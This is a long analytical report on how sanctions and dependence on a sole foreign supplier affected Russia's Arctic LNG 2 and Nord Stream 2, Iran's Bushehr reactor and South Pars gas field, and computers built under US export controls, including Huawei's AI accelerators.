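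The ship drifted for almost two months with two of its four gas tanks destroyed and about 700 tonnes of fuel on board, according to The Maritime Executive's *Libya to Secure Drifting Hulk of Russian Gas Carrier* (2026). Early reports had said that it sank. Russia said the wreck was the responsibility of whichever state it ended up near, which turned out to be Libya.

Libya's National Oil Corporation hired a salvage firm, with help from the Italian energy company Eni, to secure the Arctic Metagaz, a drifting LNG carrier (Schuler, 2026, *Libya Contracts Salvage Firm to Secure Explosive LNG Carrier Drifting Towards Coast*). Tow cables snapped several times before a harbour tug anchored the ship off Benghazi in late April. Sanctions on Russia's energy industry reportedly made the work harder (The Maritime Executive, *Libya Resumes Monitoring Arctic Metagaz as Report Details Ukrainian Attack*).

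Nobody has publicly named an insurer that paid. Pravda.ru, which is not a strong source, reports that the ship had no Western insurance and that the terms of any Russian policy are unknown. Kommersant identifies the ship's owner in 2025 as Ocean Speedstar Solutions, an Indian company. That company may have borne the loss, or a Russian insurer or a hidden Russian owner may have covered it.

Novatek or a trader acting for it most likely bore the loss of the cargo, unless a Chinese buyer had already paid. A full load would have been worth perhaps $25 million at the previous week's Asian price, less a 35% discount. Libya paid at least the initial costs of the salvage. It could try to recover them from the ship and its cargo, but the hull was burnt out and the gas was leaking, so both were poor security for a claim.

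The attack also slowed Novatek's shipments. Russia sent its other LNG carriers around southern Africa instead of through the Mediterranean, according to gCaptain's *Stricken Russian LNG Tanker 'Arctic Metagaz' Anchored Off Libya After Two-Month Odyssey*. The project had about a dozen carriers at the time, so it lost roughly a twelfth of its fleet, and the remaining ships made fewer voyages. Even a generous insurance payment would not have covered both the lost ship and the lost voyages.

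### Nord Stream 2 was finished but never sold any gas

Nord Stream 2, Gazprom's pair of gas pipelines from Russia to Germany under the Baltic, lost its contractors one after another. In December 2019 the US enacted a law threatening sanctions against the owners of ships that laid its pipe. Allseas, the Swiss-Dutch contractor, stopped work the next day, when it had laid about 94% of the route and needed only weeks to finish.

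| What left | When it left | What replaced it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allseas, the pipelaying contractor | December 2019 | The Russian barge Fortuna, later joined by the Russian ship Akademik Cherskiy | Almost 12 months to resume, 21 months to finish |
| Western insurers, including Zurich | By February 2021 | Apparently Russian insurers | No visible stoppage |
| DNV, the Norwegian technical certifier | January 2021 | Other technical experts | At most nine months, until gas entered the first line |

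During the year without pipelaying, Gazprom brought the Akademik Cherskiy from Russia's Pacific coast and had to prepare it for the work. Denmark also had to change its permit, because the Allseas ships used thrusters to hold their position and the Fortuna uses anchors, which were a concern there because old munitions lie on the seabed. Replacing the contractor therefore also required a new permission, much as replacing the turbines at Arctic LNG 2 required a new power plant.

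Insurers and the certifier were easier to replace, at least well enough for work to continue. Another US law exposed both to sanctions from January 2021, and in February the State Department named 18 companies, mostly insurers, that had left the project or promised to. Pipelaying in Danish waters resumed at about the same time. Washington later sanctioned a small Russian insurer over the project. The nine months in the table probably overstate the delay from losing DNV, because nobody could certify the pipeline until the Fortuna finished it in September 2021.

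Nord Stream 2 still needed approval from the German energy regulator, which no supplier could replace. The regulator paused its review in November 2021 over the operator's legal form, and the German government stopped the process on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Explosions that September wrecked one of the pipeline's two lines, and it has never delivered gas to a customer.

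Western insurance does not guarantee a payout either. Nord Stream AG, which operates the older Nord Stream pipeline, is claiming about €580 million for the same explosions from Lloyd's Insurance Company and Arch Insurance, which dispute the claim, citing clauses in the policy, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. Nord Stream AG at least has a solvent insurer and a court in which to argue, while the owner of the Arctic Metagaz may have neither.

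### One terminal and a 30–40% discount

Almost all of Arctic LNG 2's gas goes through one terminal at Beihai, owned by the Chinese state company PipeChina. If the United States sanctioned the terminal, China's other importers could keep operating as before. Britain sanctioned the terminal in October 2025, but deliveries continued.

PipeChina is preparing another terminal for sanctioned Russian LNG, according to gCaptain's *China Lines Up Second LNG Terminal for Sanctioned Russian Cargoes, Sources Say* (2026). Arctida identifies it as Longkou Nanshan in northern China, with a planned capacity of 5 million tonnes a year. It is closer to Kamchatka than Beihai is, so each carrier could make more trips.

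Novatek has had to sell the plant's cargoes at a discount. Lenta.ru's *Прибыль одной из крупнейших газовых компаний России рухнула* (2026) cites Reuters for a range of 30–40%, and Arctida gave the same range in June. Arctida attributes the discount to the buyers' risk of secondary sanctions. The buyers' bargaining power must matter too, because Novatek's ships have almost nowhere else to go.

Sellers have tried to find other customers. Stapczynski's *Russia offers sanctioned LNG to energy-hungry Asia at 40% discount* reports that in April 2026 little-known intermediaries were offering sanctioned Russian gas in South Asia at 40% below the market price. They said they could supply papers showing it came from a country such as Oman or Nigeria. Bloomberg could not confirm any sales. Bangladesh and India were desperately short of gas at the time, so this is strong evidence that the American threat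 still deters buyers outside China.

### What the plant earns

Two trains with a capacity of 6.6 million tonnes a year each could make 12.1 million tonnes in 11 months. Exports of 4.25 million give a utilisation, actual output as a share of designed output, of about 35%. If Novatek sold at a 35% discount, it kept 65% of the price on 35% of the volume:

0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23

The plant earned about 23% of what two full trains would have earned at the full price. That share would be 21% with a 40% discount and 25% with a 30% discount. Utilisation affects the share more, and it depends on what is counted as part of the plant.

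| Capacity used for comparison | Utilisation, January–November 2026 | Income as a share of full output at full price |
|---|---|---|
| Two trains, with Train 2 at half capacity | 47% | 30% |
| Two full trains | 35% | 23% |
| All three planned trains | 23% | 15% |

The first row allows for the missing power modules that have held Train 2 to about half its output. More than half of even this reduced capacity went unused over the year, so ships and customers limited the plant more than machinery did. In July and August, when exports passed 500,000 tonnes a month, the plant reached about 60% of the reduced capacity.

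These figures use exports in place of output, so they leave out gas in the plant's own tanks. They also leave out costs. An ordinary exporter would not have to pay for the nuclear icebreakers, storage units and long voyages, so the share of normal profit must be lower than the share of normal income.

### Higher prices after the Strait of Hormuz closed

In 2026, a war in the Gulf raised LNG prices by more than enough to offset the discount. The effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz and a halt at Qatar's main plant threatened about a fifth of the world's LNG supply. Swissinfo's *Asian LNG Dips From Three-Year High as Traders Weigh Hormuz Plan* (2026) reports that the Asian price more than doubled within a week, to about $23.80 per million British thermal units. Kommersant gives an average of $29.50 for November.

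| Time in 2026 | Asian market price | Price after a 35% discount | Income from a 74,000-tonne cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week before the closure | Under $11.90 | Under $7.75 | Under $30 million |
| Early March | $23.80 | $15.50 | About $60 million |
| November average | $29.50 | $19.20 | About $74 million |

After the closure, a discounted Russian cargo brought in more than a full-price cargo had a week before. At the March price less 35%, the plant's 4.25 million tonnes would be worth about $3.4 billion. About half of that $3.4 billion would come from the lucky rise in prices, and the total is still only about 46% of the roughly $7.5 billion that Novatek could have expected in a normal year from two full trains selling at the old price.

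It is harder to tell whether the percentage discount changed. Arctida's June figure matches the range Reuters had reported by February, but Arctida may just be repeating that range. The 40% offers in April also suggest that the percentage stayed the same. If it did, the discount grew from about $4 to about $10 per unit, and the Chinese buyers took a large part of the gain from the war.

The 23% figure also assumes that an unsanctioned plant would have sold at the market price. Novatek's partners had planned to buy on long-term contracts, which usually follow the price of oil. Before the war, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates typically charged 12.6–12.7% of the Brent oil price, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Disruption Shifts LNG Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). With oil at $100 a barrel, that is about $12.65, less than half the November market price. If an unsanctioned Arctic LNG 2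 would have sold on similar terms, sanctions cost it less in 2026 than the 23% figure suggests.

### Did the sanctions work?

When the United States listed the project in November 2023, Geoffrey Pyatt, the State Department's senior energy official, said the aim was to kill it. By that standard the sanctions failed, because the plant runs, has regular customers and, by The Insider's calculation, supplied about 84% of the growth in Russia's LNG exports in January–November 2026. In June, *Российский СПГ-проект возрождается после удара США* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, compared the project to a phoenix. Exports more than tripled in a year without relief from sanctions, and the fleet and the number of terminals are still growing.

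The opposing argument is that the plant has earned much less than it could have. If all three trains had opened on schedule and run at full capacity, they would have made about 38 million tonnes by the end of November 2026. The plant had exported less than 6 million, or about 15%. Few plants open on schedule and run full from the first day, so sanctions did not cause all of this gap. But the plant sold most of its gas at a steep discount and earned nothing in the first 20 months.

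Gas now flows, but that doesn't show that the project is profitable either. Once a plant is built, its owner does better selling at any price that covers the running costs than leaving it idle. So Novatek would accept a 35% discount even if it never recovered the $21 billion it and its partners planned to spend.

Novatek's accounts don't settle the matter, because the company has enough cash coming in to keep a weak project going for a long time. Its profit fell sharply in 2025, but one-off non-cash items reduced it by 301 billion roubles, according to Vedomosti's *Чистая прибыль «Новатэка» по МСФО сократилась до 186 млрд рублей* (2026). Cash from its operations rose by 41%.

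Exports from Portovaya and Vysotsk, Russia's two smaller sanctioned LNG plants, almost stopped after the United States imposed sanctions, according to Kommersant's *Газ ищет выход* (2026). Portovaya still sent about 209,000 tonnes to China by the Arctic route between June and November. Arctic LNG 2 may have recovered better because it was important enough for Russia to find it a fleet and for China to set aside a terminal.

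The financial case that the sanctions worked is stronger for the period up to August 2025 than for the months since. The sanctions stopped all sales for 20 months and have held utilisation to about a third since then, but the trade has still grown. Much of the improvement in income came from a war that could end.

Competition from Yamal LNG, Novatek's older plant, could slow Arctic LNG 2's growth. Yamal sends about 80% of its output to Europe, but from 1 January 2027 the EU will ban Russian LNG even under long-term contracts. According to a Norwegian study cited by The Insider, Yamal may need another 25 to 35 carriers to send that gas to Asia instead. Chinese companies can buy from Yamal with less risk because it is not under US sanctions, and they were already importing less LNG in 2026 because of the high price. Arctic LNG 2 may have to offer them a larger discount to keep them as customers.

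## Depending on one remaining foreign partner

Arctic LNG 2 sells almost all its gas to one country, at a large discount. A builder that can buy from only one country has a similar problem, and it may need that supplier long after the plant opens. Iran has depended on Russia this way at its Bushehr nuclear power station since the 1990s. When a French company left South Pars phase 11, an offshore gas project, Iran expected the Chinese partner to stay, but it left too.

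### What a sole supplier can ask for

Suppose a finished plant would be worth $3 billion to its owner, and the remaining work would cost a supplier $1 billion. If several suppliers compete, the price should end up a little above $1 billion. A sole supplier can ask for almost $3 billion, because the owner still gains slightly by paying. The price they agree on depends on which side can more easily go without a deal.

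The owner's bargaining position can get worse as work proceeds. If the supplier stops after the owner has paid $600 million of an agreed $1 billion, the owner would still gain by paying up to $3 billion for the last $400 million of work. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A fixed-price contract should prevent it, but is little use to an owner who can't hire anyone else.

A sole supplier can also work slowly, or withhold delivery until it gets a political concession. Its power is limited because it wants to be paid and to win further orders, and because its other customers can see how it behaves.

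### How Iran lost its German builder

In August 1975 Kraftwerk Union, a joint venture of the German companies Siemens and AEG, began building two reactors of 1,196 megawatts each at Bushehr. It was to finish both in 1981 for $4.3 billion, according to *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (Vaez and Sadjadpour, 2013), a study for the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment.

Work stopped in July 1979 because Iran's revolutionary government abandoned its contracts, not because of sanctions. The government saw the nuclear programme as a costly Western imposition. One reactor was about 85% complete and the other about half, and Iran had already spent nearly $2.8 billion. Western countries then refused to deliver machinery that Iran had paid for. In 1982 an arbitration ruling required the German companies to hand over about 80,000 pieces of equipment, but Iran got no compensation for the unfinished reactors.

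Iraq attacked the plant seven times between 1984 and 1988. German engineers later estimated that repairing the damage from the attacks and the weather would cost $2.9–4.6 billion.

When Iran tried to revive the project in the late 1980s, the German government, worried about nuclear weapons, persuaded Siemens to withdraw, according to AFP's *Bushehr* (2026). American opposition deterred other suppliers. A. Q. Khan, whose network supplied Iran's centrifuges, visited the site twice, but he was not capable of finishing a power reactor, which left Russia as the only candidate.

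### Russia needed the order too

Russia agreed in 1992 to help Iran build a nuclear plant, and in January 1995 it signed a contract to finish the first reactor. Published prices range from about $800 million to $1.24 billion. AFP gives 1999 as the target date, though Vaez and Sadjadpour give 2001.

Russia was in a weak position when it signed. Rosatom's *Technologies of the East and the West combined at Bushehr NPP* (2015) describes the survival of the Russian nuclear industry as at stake, because its builders needed a large order to keep their staff. Iran was therefore able to require the Russians to use the German equipment stored at the site, which it hoped would save money.

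Adapting the unfinished German plant to a Russian reactor caused years of extra work. The reactor did not fit the German foundations, and Vaez and Sadjadpour put the cost of solving this at $140 million. Iran had no complete list of what the Germans had left behind. The Russian engineers first designed for similar Russian equipment, then changed the plans as they found out what was there. They eventually accepted about 47,000 of the 80,000 German pieces. Another 11,000 seemed to work but had no specifications or manuals, and the Russians discarded the rest.

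The turbine was even harder. A Ukrainian company made one that would fit the German building, but under American pressure Ukraine refused to supply it. The standard Russian turbine was too long, and changing the foundation would have destroyed the building, so a Russian factory made a shorter version that exists nowhere else.

Sanctions also kept the Russian builders from replacing the plant's large cooling machines. The builders first rejected the old German machines because these had no documentation. They looked for replacements in other countries, including South Korea, but every potential supplier refused because of sanctions on Iran. The builders finally got the German machines to meet the safety rules in 2008.

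Old parts were still causing problems just before the plant opened. In February 2011 all four of its 1970s German emergency cooling pumps broke during tests and sent metal shavings into the cooling water. Engineers had to unload all 163 fuel assemblies. Rosatom reports that even the Iranian customer now accepts that a new reactor would have been cheaper. Rosatom has an interest in blaming Iran's condition, but some Iranian critics cited by Vaez and Sadjadpour reached the same conclusion.

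### Unpaid bills, fuel and American pressure

Iran was supposed to do part of the construction itself but failed to, so in 1998 the Russian contractor took over the whole job. Delivery of the main equipment began only in 2001, two years after the plant should have opened.

By 2007, Russia and Iran were arguing openly about money. World Nuclear News' *Financial problems contribute to Bushehr delays* (2007) reports that Iran had apparently paid less than a quarter of its January bill and none of its February instalment. Iranian officials denied paying late and blamed Russia for refusing to accept euros instead of dollars without a change to the contract. The Russian contractor, Atomstroyexport, said it had already lent Iran $140 million to keep construction going.

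Russia had promised to deliver the fuel six months before start-up, so it had a delivery it could withhold. Digges (2007) reported that the delays delighted officials in Washington, who took them as a sign that Moscow was beginning to fear a nuclear Iran. A commentator in Energy Daily asked where Iran would put the fuel if the plant wasn't ready.

Russia delivered 82 tonnes of fuel in eight shipments in 2007 and 2008, according to The Moscow Times' *Bushehr Nuclear Plant Sees More Delays*. The reactor did not start until 2011, so the fuel dispute probably delayed the project little, if at all.

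The United States tried to stop Russia from finishing the Bushehr plant because it feared the plant would help Iran build nuclear weapons. AFP reports that Russia obtained a waiver by agreeing with Iran to supply the fuel and take it back after use. American objections also led Russia to drop a plan to build Iran an enrichment plant, so the pressure changed what Iran could buy as well as when it arrived.

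According to AFP, many analysts and diplomats believe Russia delayed Bushehr on purpose, mainly to make Iran cooperate with UN nuclear inspectors. Iranian politicians disagreed about this. RIA Novosti's *Iran blames technical problems for Bushehr NPP delay* (2008) quotes the chairman of parliament's national security committee calling the problems "purely technical". In August 2011 another lawmaker, Asgar Jalalian, accused the Russians of dishonesty, saying that the contracts had no clear price ceiling or end date and that Russia had broken a promise to transfer technology.

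The engineering problems were serious enough to explain a long delay even if Russia was not stalling. But they would also have given Russia a good excuse to go slowly, and Iran could not ask a rival supplier whether the work needed to take so long.

Engineers started the reactor in May 2011 and connected it to the grid that September, 12 years after the 1999 target. It reached full power in 2012, and Russia handed it over to Iran in September 2013.

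### What the $8–11 billion includes

Iran has kept the plant's exact cost secret, and published estimates cover different things.

| Estimate | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $2 billion | Iran's payments by August 2011, at least twice the planned $1 billion | Jalalian, in The Moscow Times |
| About $5 billion | Completing the plant | Unnamed estimates cited by Kasraie |
| $8–11 billion | "Total construction costs", without a breakdown | Energy analyst Umud Shokri, quoted by Kasraie |
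| Almost $11 billion | The German contract of 1975 and the Russian contract of 1995, in 2013 dollars | Vaez and Sadjadpour |

Kasraie (2026) writes in *The immense cost of Iran's nuclear program* that the exact cost is extremely difficult to establish because Iran does not let in independent observers. A cost of $8–11 billion for 915 megawatts is roughly $8,700–12,000 per kilowatt.

Vaez and Sadjadpour added up contract prices, not payments. Their total includes the full price of two German reactors, which Iran did not fully pay for, and leaves out any overrun on the Russian contract. The currency conversion is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, they value the German contract alone at nearly $21 billion in 2012 dollars.

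Adding up actual payments gives a similar total. The study values Iran's spending on the German contract at $9.6 billion in 2012 dollars, and the Russian contract price would be about $1.9 billion adjusted for US inflation. Together that is $11.5 billion, so $11 billion is plausible. But Iran spent more than four-fifths of the $11.5 billion before Russia was involved.

The first two rows of the table are therefore a better guide to what dependence on Russia cost. They suggest that Iran paid two to five times the planned price, though one estimate comes from a politician who was blaming Russia and the other has no named author. *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr* (Hibbs 2014) reports that Russia nevertheless lost hundreds of millions of dollars on the first reactor. Most of the extra money probably went into making old German parts and new Russian ones work together.

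### Attack and evacuation at Bushehr

Iran ordered two reactors in 2014. Workers poured the first concrete for one of them, unit 2, in 2019, and as of September 2024 Iran aimed to start it in 2029, according to World Nuclear News.

The US-Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026. By 4 April the Bushehr site had been targeted five times, AFP reports, and Iranian state media said the latest strike had killed a security guard. Russia began evacuating its remaining 198 employees that day. Their presence had evidently not protected the site. More than 700 Russian staff left in all, and none were hurt, according to Vedomosti's *«Росатом» восстановит численность сотрудников на АЭС «Бушер» до 200 человек* (2026).

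The number of Russians at the site fell to 20 in May and was only 25 by 10 August. It rose to 135 by 11 October and 180 by 13 November, when Rosatom's chief executive, Likhachev, said he planned to raise it to 300 soon (Interfax's *Число российских специалистов на площадке АЭС "Бушер" нарастят до 300*). He hoped to return to the planned pace of work during 2027. On 29 November Russia's ambassador told the Iranian newspaper Farhikhtegan that construction of units 2 and 3 was continuing.

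Some work continued after the evacuation. About 2,200 Iranian contractors had returned by May and were reinforcing and concreting unit 2, according to Eruygur (2026). Factories in Russia also kept making the main equipment. Likhachev said at the time that the reactor for unit 2 was more than 60% complete and its steam generators 50%, and that Rosatom planned to start shipping key equipment in 2027. The unfinished parts were safe from air strikes because they were still in Russia, but Iran will have to wait for them.

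Rosatom dates the restart of construction on the new units to 22 September, so it may not count the earlier Iranian work as a full restart. It has not published a new opening date for unit 2. If the project loses one to two years in total, the 2029 target becomes 2030 or 2031. That assumes the original target was realistic and that the fighting does not resume.

A foreign partner may have to pull its staff out of a war zone even when it wants to finish the job. Many sanctioned projects face some risk of this, because the dispute that led to the sanctions can also lead to an attack. A domestic contractor is less likely to leave. During the same war, rockets hit the yard where Iranian workers were building a platform for South Pars phase 11, but construction continued, according to Tehran Times' *South Pars Phase 11 on verge of producing 1b cubic feet*. The account comes from Iran's oil ministry,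 which would have an interest in reporting that work continued.

### Two partners left South Pars phase 11

Under the phase 11 contract of July 2017, Total held 50.1%, CNPC 30% and the Iranian company Petropars 19.9%. Total expected the first gas in 2021. When the United States announced in May 2018 that it would reimpose sanctions, Total said it would leave unless Washington exempted it. It explained that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States.

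Total left that August, and the Chinese company CNPC took over its share. CNPC did little work, and in October 2019 Iran's oil minister announced that the company had withdrawn too. CNPC has said less about its reasons than Total did, but it has far more business outside Iran than in it, and secondary sanctions could have threatened that business.

Even a small risk of losing other business could be enough to make a partner leave. If a company expects to earn $1 billion from a project but could lose $50 billion of other business, a 2% chance of that loss cancels the whole gain. CNPC seems to have made a similar trade-off at Arctic LNG 2 in 2023. A partner's nationality is therefore a poor guide to whether it will stay. A small company with no dollar business might be more reliable, but it would probably lack the money and skills for a project this large.

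Petropars continued alone. It saved time by moving a platform from another part of the field and produced the first gas in August 2023, about two years after Total's target. This first location produced around 400 million cubic feet a day, a fifth of the planned total for phase 11. Its output reached 1 billion cubic feet a day from 12 wells in October 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Domestic breakthrough*.

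That is only half of the 2 billion cubic feet a day that Iran wants from the project, which will cost nearly $4 billion and have 27 wells, according to Kayhan's *South Pars Phase 11 Set to Reach Full Output in Two Months*. The other half needs a second platform, whose upper section was about 50% complete in October. Petropars plans to start production there with four to six wells and add one every four months for about three years. Even if the platform started producing in 2027, phase 11 would not reach full output until about 2030.

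Petropars also has to deal with falling pressure in the field. Total had planned to install offshore compressors to keep the gas flowing, which nobody had done at South Pars before. Petropars now plans its own pressure-boosting work. Its progress so far shows that Iranian companies can drill wells and build platforms without foreign partners, but the compressors will be harder.

### What the partner controls after the plant opens

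At Bushehr, Russia's strongest hold over Iran is fuel. The 1992 agreement requires Russia to supply fuel for the life of the plant, but the first commercial contract covered only ten years. Hibbs explains that Iran can't simply make its own because it has no licence to use the Russian designs for the fuel and the reactor core. If Iran used its own fuel anyway, it would lose Russia's safety and performance guarantees.

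Iran also lacked the capacity to enrich enough uranium for the reactor. Hibbs calculated in 2014 that enriching even a quarter of the reactor's yearly fuel would take more than the 19,000 centrifuges Iran had at the time.

Russia does not appear to have used this power to charge a very high price. The first ten years of fuel were to cost $300 million, or $30 million a year, while Vaez and Sadjadpour put a year's supply for a similar reactor at about $55 million on the world market in 2011. This comparison overstates the discount, because the two sides had agreed the price in the 1990s. Vaez and Sadjadpour also cite an estimate that an idle reactor would cost Iran at least $200 million a year, so Russia could raise the price of fuel a great deal before Iran would prefer to shut the plant down.

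Iran depends on Russian staff less than the evacuation might suggest. Iranian operators could run the plant for months almost by themselves, but they still wanted Russian help to overhaul it. In May 2026, the reactor was running at 100% of its capacity with 20 Rosatom employees on site. Rosatom sent service staff back for unit 1 in the autumn, and 31 specialists were working on a planned shutdown for repairs and refuelling by mid-November.

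Spare parts are probably a bigger problem at Bushehr than at an ordinary reactor, since no other plant has the same mixture of German and Russian equipment. Probably only the factory that made the shortened turbine has the drawings and tools for it. Software can create a similar dependence if only the supplier can safely update or repair it. Vaez and Sadjadpour report that the Stuxnet virus contaminated Bushehr's control systems in 2010. Iranian officials said it had infected only employees' laptops, and outsiders can't check which account is right.

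Unit 1 has been useful to Iran despite all this. The Russian ambassador said it had produced more than 80 billion kilowatt-hours by November 2026. That is about two-thirds of what it could have produced running constantly since September 2011. Some of the shortfall dates from its first years, when operators shut it down after finding loose bolts under the fuel. NTI, a Washington research group, also recorded a generator malfunction in those years.

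Phase 11 depends much less on a foreign partner. It needs no imported fuel and has Iranian staff, and Total and CNPC left before installing anything that only they could maintain. Iran waited longer for its gas, but no foreign company can now shut off the wells.

### When the partner has its own reasons to finish

Russia eventually finished the reactor at Bushehr, which is the best argument for relying on a partner with a strategic interest. It wanted to save its nuclear industry, and it also gained influence over Iran. It completed the work at a loss, supplied the fuel, and returned to the site within months of a war. An ordinary company would probably have given up much earlier.

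But Russia faced a weaker threat at Bushehr than CNPC did at South Pars. UN sanctions exempted the reactor's equipment, and Washington came to accept the plant after the fuel agreement. Bushehr therefore doesn't show whether Russia would have stayed if finishing the plant had put the rest of Rosatom's foreign business at risk. Russia now has less to lose from further American sanctions because it is already under so many. That may make it a more loyal partner for Iran, but the sanctions also leave Russia with fewer foreign suppliers.

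A partner's strategic interest can also give it a reason to delay. If Russia wanted influence over Iran, an almost finished reactor was at least as useful to it as a finished one. Iran could tolerate the wait because a reactor that opens 12 years late can still sell electricity for decades, but accelerators would be obsolete long before such a delay ended.

Iran has nevertheless chosen Russia again. In September 2025 it signed a $25 billion agreement with a Rosatom company for four more reactors at Sirik, on its southern coast, according to Tehran Times' *Rosatom to increase workforce at Bushehr nuclear plant to 300*. Iran may have been satisfied with Russia's work, but it also had few other suppliers. Rosatom has promised to finish the reactors at Bushehr but is more cautious about new plants. Likhachev said in November 2026 that their progress would depend on the political, military and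 economic situation in Iran (Vedomosti, *«Росатом» планирует увеличить число сотрудников на АЭС «Бушер» до 300 человек*, 2026).

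## Computers built under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of powerful computers for decades, and the computers other countries built in response are closer precedents for an AI cluster than gas plants and reactors are. India built its own machines after Washington refused to sell it a Cray supercomputer in the late 1980s. China upgraded its Tianhe-2 supercomputer with Chinese accelerators after Washington blocked exports of Intel's in 2015. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, and China's response is by far the largest of these cases.

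### India replaced a Cray with British chips

India wanted a Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest computers then on sale. The United States refused because the machine could have military uses, according to Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998), but it allowed India a smaller Cray for weather forecasting. The Indian government then set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* describes its first mission as building a machine with a peak speed of one gigaflop, a billion calculations a second. C-DAC had three years and 300 million rupees, roughly $20 million at the time.

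C-DAC linked many slow processors, called transputers, whereas a Cray got its speed from a few very fast ones. The British company Inmos had designed transputers to pass data to one another. Geospatial World points out that the transputer was English and so fell outside the US embargo. C-DAC delivered a 64-processor PARAM 8000 in August 1991, about three years after work began.

That machine was much slower than the Cray. A transputer could do about 4 million calculations a second at best, so 64 of them reached about a quarter of C-DAC's target and a tenth of the peak speed of a full Y-MP. C-DAC needed 256 to reach one gigaflop. Programmers also had to divide each problem among the processors, which works much better for some problems than others. It worked for India's space agency, which used a PARAM to process radar images from satellites.

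A PARAM cost about $350,000, compared with millions for most Crays, and its 14 early buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. An American business lobbyist complained that the controls had hurt US companies. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to nuclear proliferation, replied that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. His argument has some merit, because India had waited three years for a slower machine.

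The PARAM machines continued to use foreign processors. Computerworld reports that a later 100-gigaflop model used chips from the American company Sun, and that a successor ten times faster used IBM's. C-DAC designed its own communications chip but had a foreign factory make it. India could build this way because the US limits applied to the performance of a complete computer, and American companies still sold it processors. Today's controls apply to the accelerators themselves, so a barred buyer can't simply buy the chips and assemble the computer at home.

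### Tianhe-2 got its upgrade about three years late

Tianhe-2, in the southern Chinese city of Guangzhou, became the world's fastest computer in June 2013. It ran at 33.86 petaflops, or about 34 million billion calculations a second, on the test used for the TOP500 ranking. It had 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators, according to IEEE Spectrum.

Tianhe-2's operators planned to double its size in 2015, to a peak of 110 petaflops, using the same Intel chips, according to TOP500. *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) says they planned to install a newer Intel accelerator. Intel needed an export licence for either chip, and the US Commerce Department refused to grant one. The department said that Tianhe-2 and three other Chinese supercomputers were being used for "nuclear explosive activities", MyJoyOnline reports.

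China must already have been developing a replacement, because its designers presented the Matrix-2000 accelerator in July 2015, only months after the refusal. Installation took much longer. In September 2017 the upgrade was only about a quarter complete, according to the computer scientist Jack Dongarra in HPCwire (2017). The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, entered the TOP500 list in June 2018, about three years late, at 61.4 petaflops. Its peak of 100.7 petaflops was 8% below the planned peak.

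The Chinese accelerator was more than twice as powerful as the one it replaced, according to The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer*. Both versions of the machine reached just over 60% of their peak speed on the TOP500 test, so the new chips were no less efficient on it. Specialists tune carefully for this well-understood test, so the result is little evidence of how easily other users could move their programs. China had replaced the accelerators and improved its own network, but the computer was not wholly Chinese because it kept its Intel processors from 2013.

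Because of the delay, the upgraded machine ranked fourth in June 2018, though its 61 petaflops would have led the ranking in 2015. China had meanwhile taken first place in June 2016 with another machine, Sunway TaihuLight, which ran at 93 petaflops on Chinese processors. The 2015 refusal therefore delayed one machine but did not keep China from the top of the list. TaihuLight's design must have begun before the refusal, so the refusal probably doesn't deserve the credit that some critics give it for China's processors.

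### Huawei has the numbers but not the speed

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, now makes China's main alternative to Nvidia's accelerators. Of the roughly 2 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 and Nvidia 678,000, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% in a year. In 2024, Huawei made about 200,000 of its main accelerator, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to the research group Epoch AI.

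Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*). IDC's figures for the first half of the year don't support this claim, though it may have become true since. The figures also count chips rather than computing power, which matters because Xu concedes that each Ascend is less powerful than its imported rivals.

Memory bandwidth, or how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, is one measure of the gap. Most of the figures below come from *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026).

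| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 terabytes | Launched in 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 terabytes | Current generation |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 terabytes | On sale, but not to China |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | 288 GB | 9.6 terabytes | Expected in early 2027 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 288 GB | 14.4 terabytes | Expected in 2028 |

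The 960 would overtake the B300 on this measure, but Nvidia has already moved on to a newer family, Rubin. The gap in arithmetic speed is wider. In 2025 Huawei said the 950 would reach one petaflop at the low precision that AI training often uses, while a B300 reaches about 4.5. A buyer would need four or five Ascend 950s to match one B300, not counting any performance lost in connecting more chips.

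Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting very large numbers of them, which uses more electricity. Its Atlas 950 SuperCluster is designed for hundreds of thousands of chips. An earlier Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384 of 2025, had 384 accelerators and about 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia rack with 72, but drew nearly four times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per calculation. The ratio may be different for the Atlas 950, but a builder who relies on weaker chips will probably still need a larger power station.

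### Memory is the hardest part for China to make

An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. The United States banned its export to China in December 2024. Only three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, make it in large volumes.

China's best candidate for making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary computer memory. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a fairly recent type, to Chinese chip designers and is due to start limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20–30% of its stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT therefore has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK hynix to get the same number of working ones. In tests, the working stacks performed more like SK hynix's previous generation.

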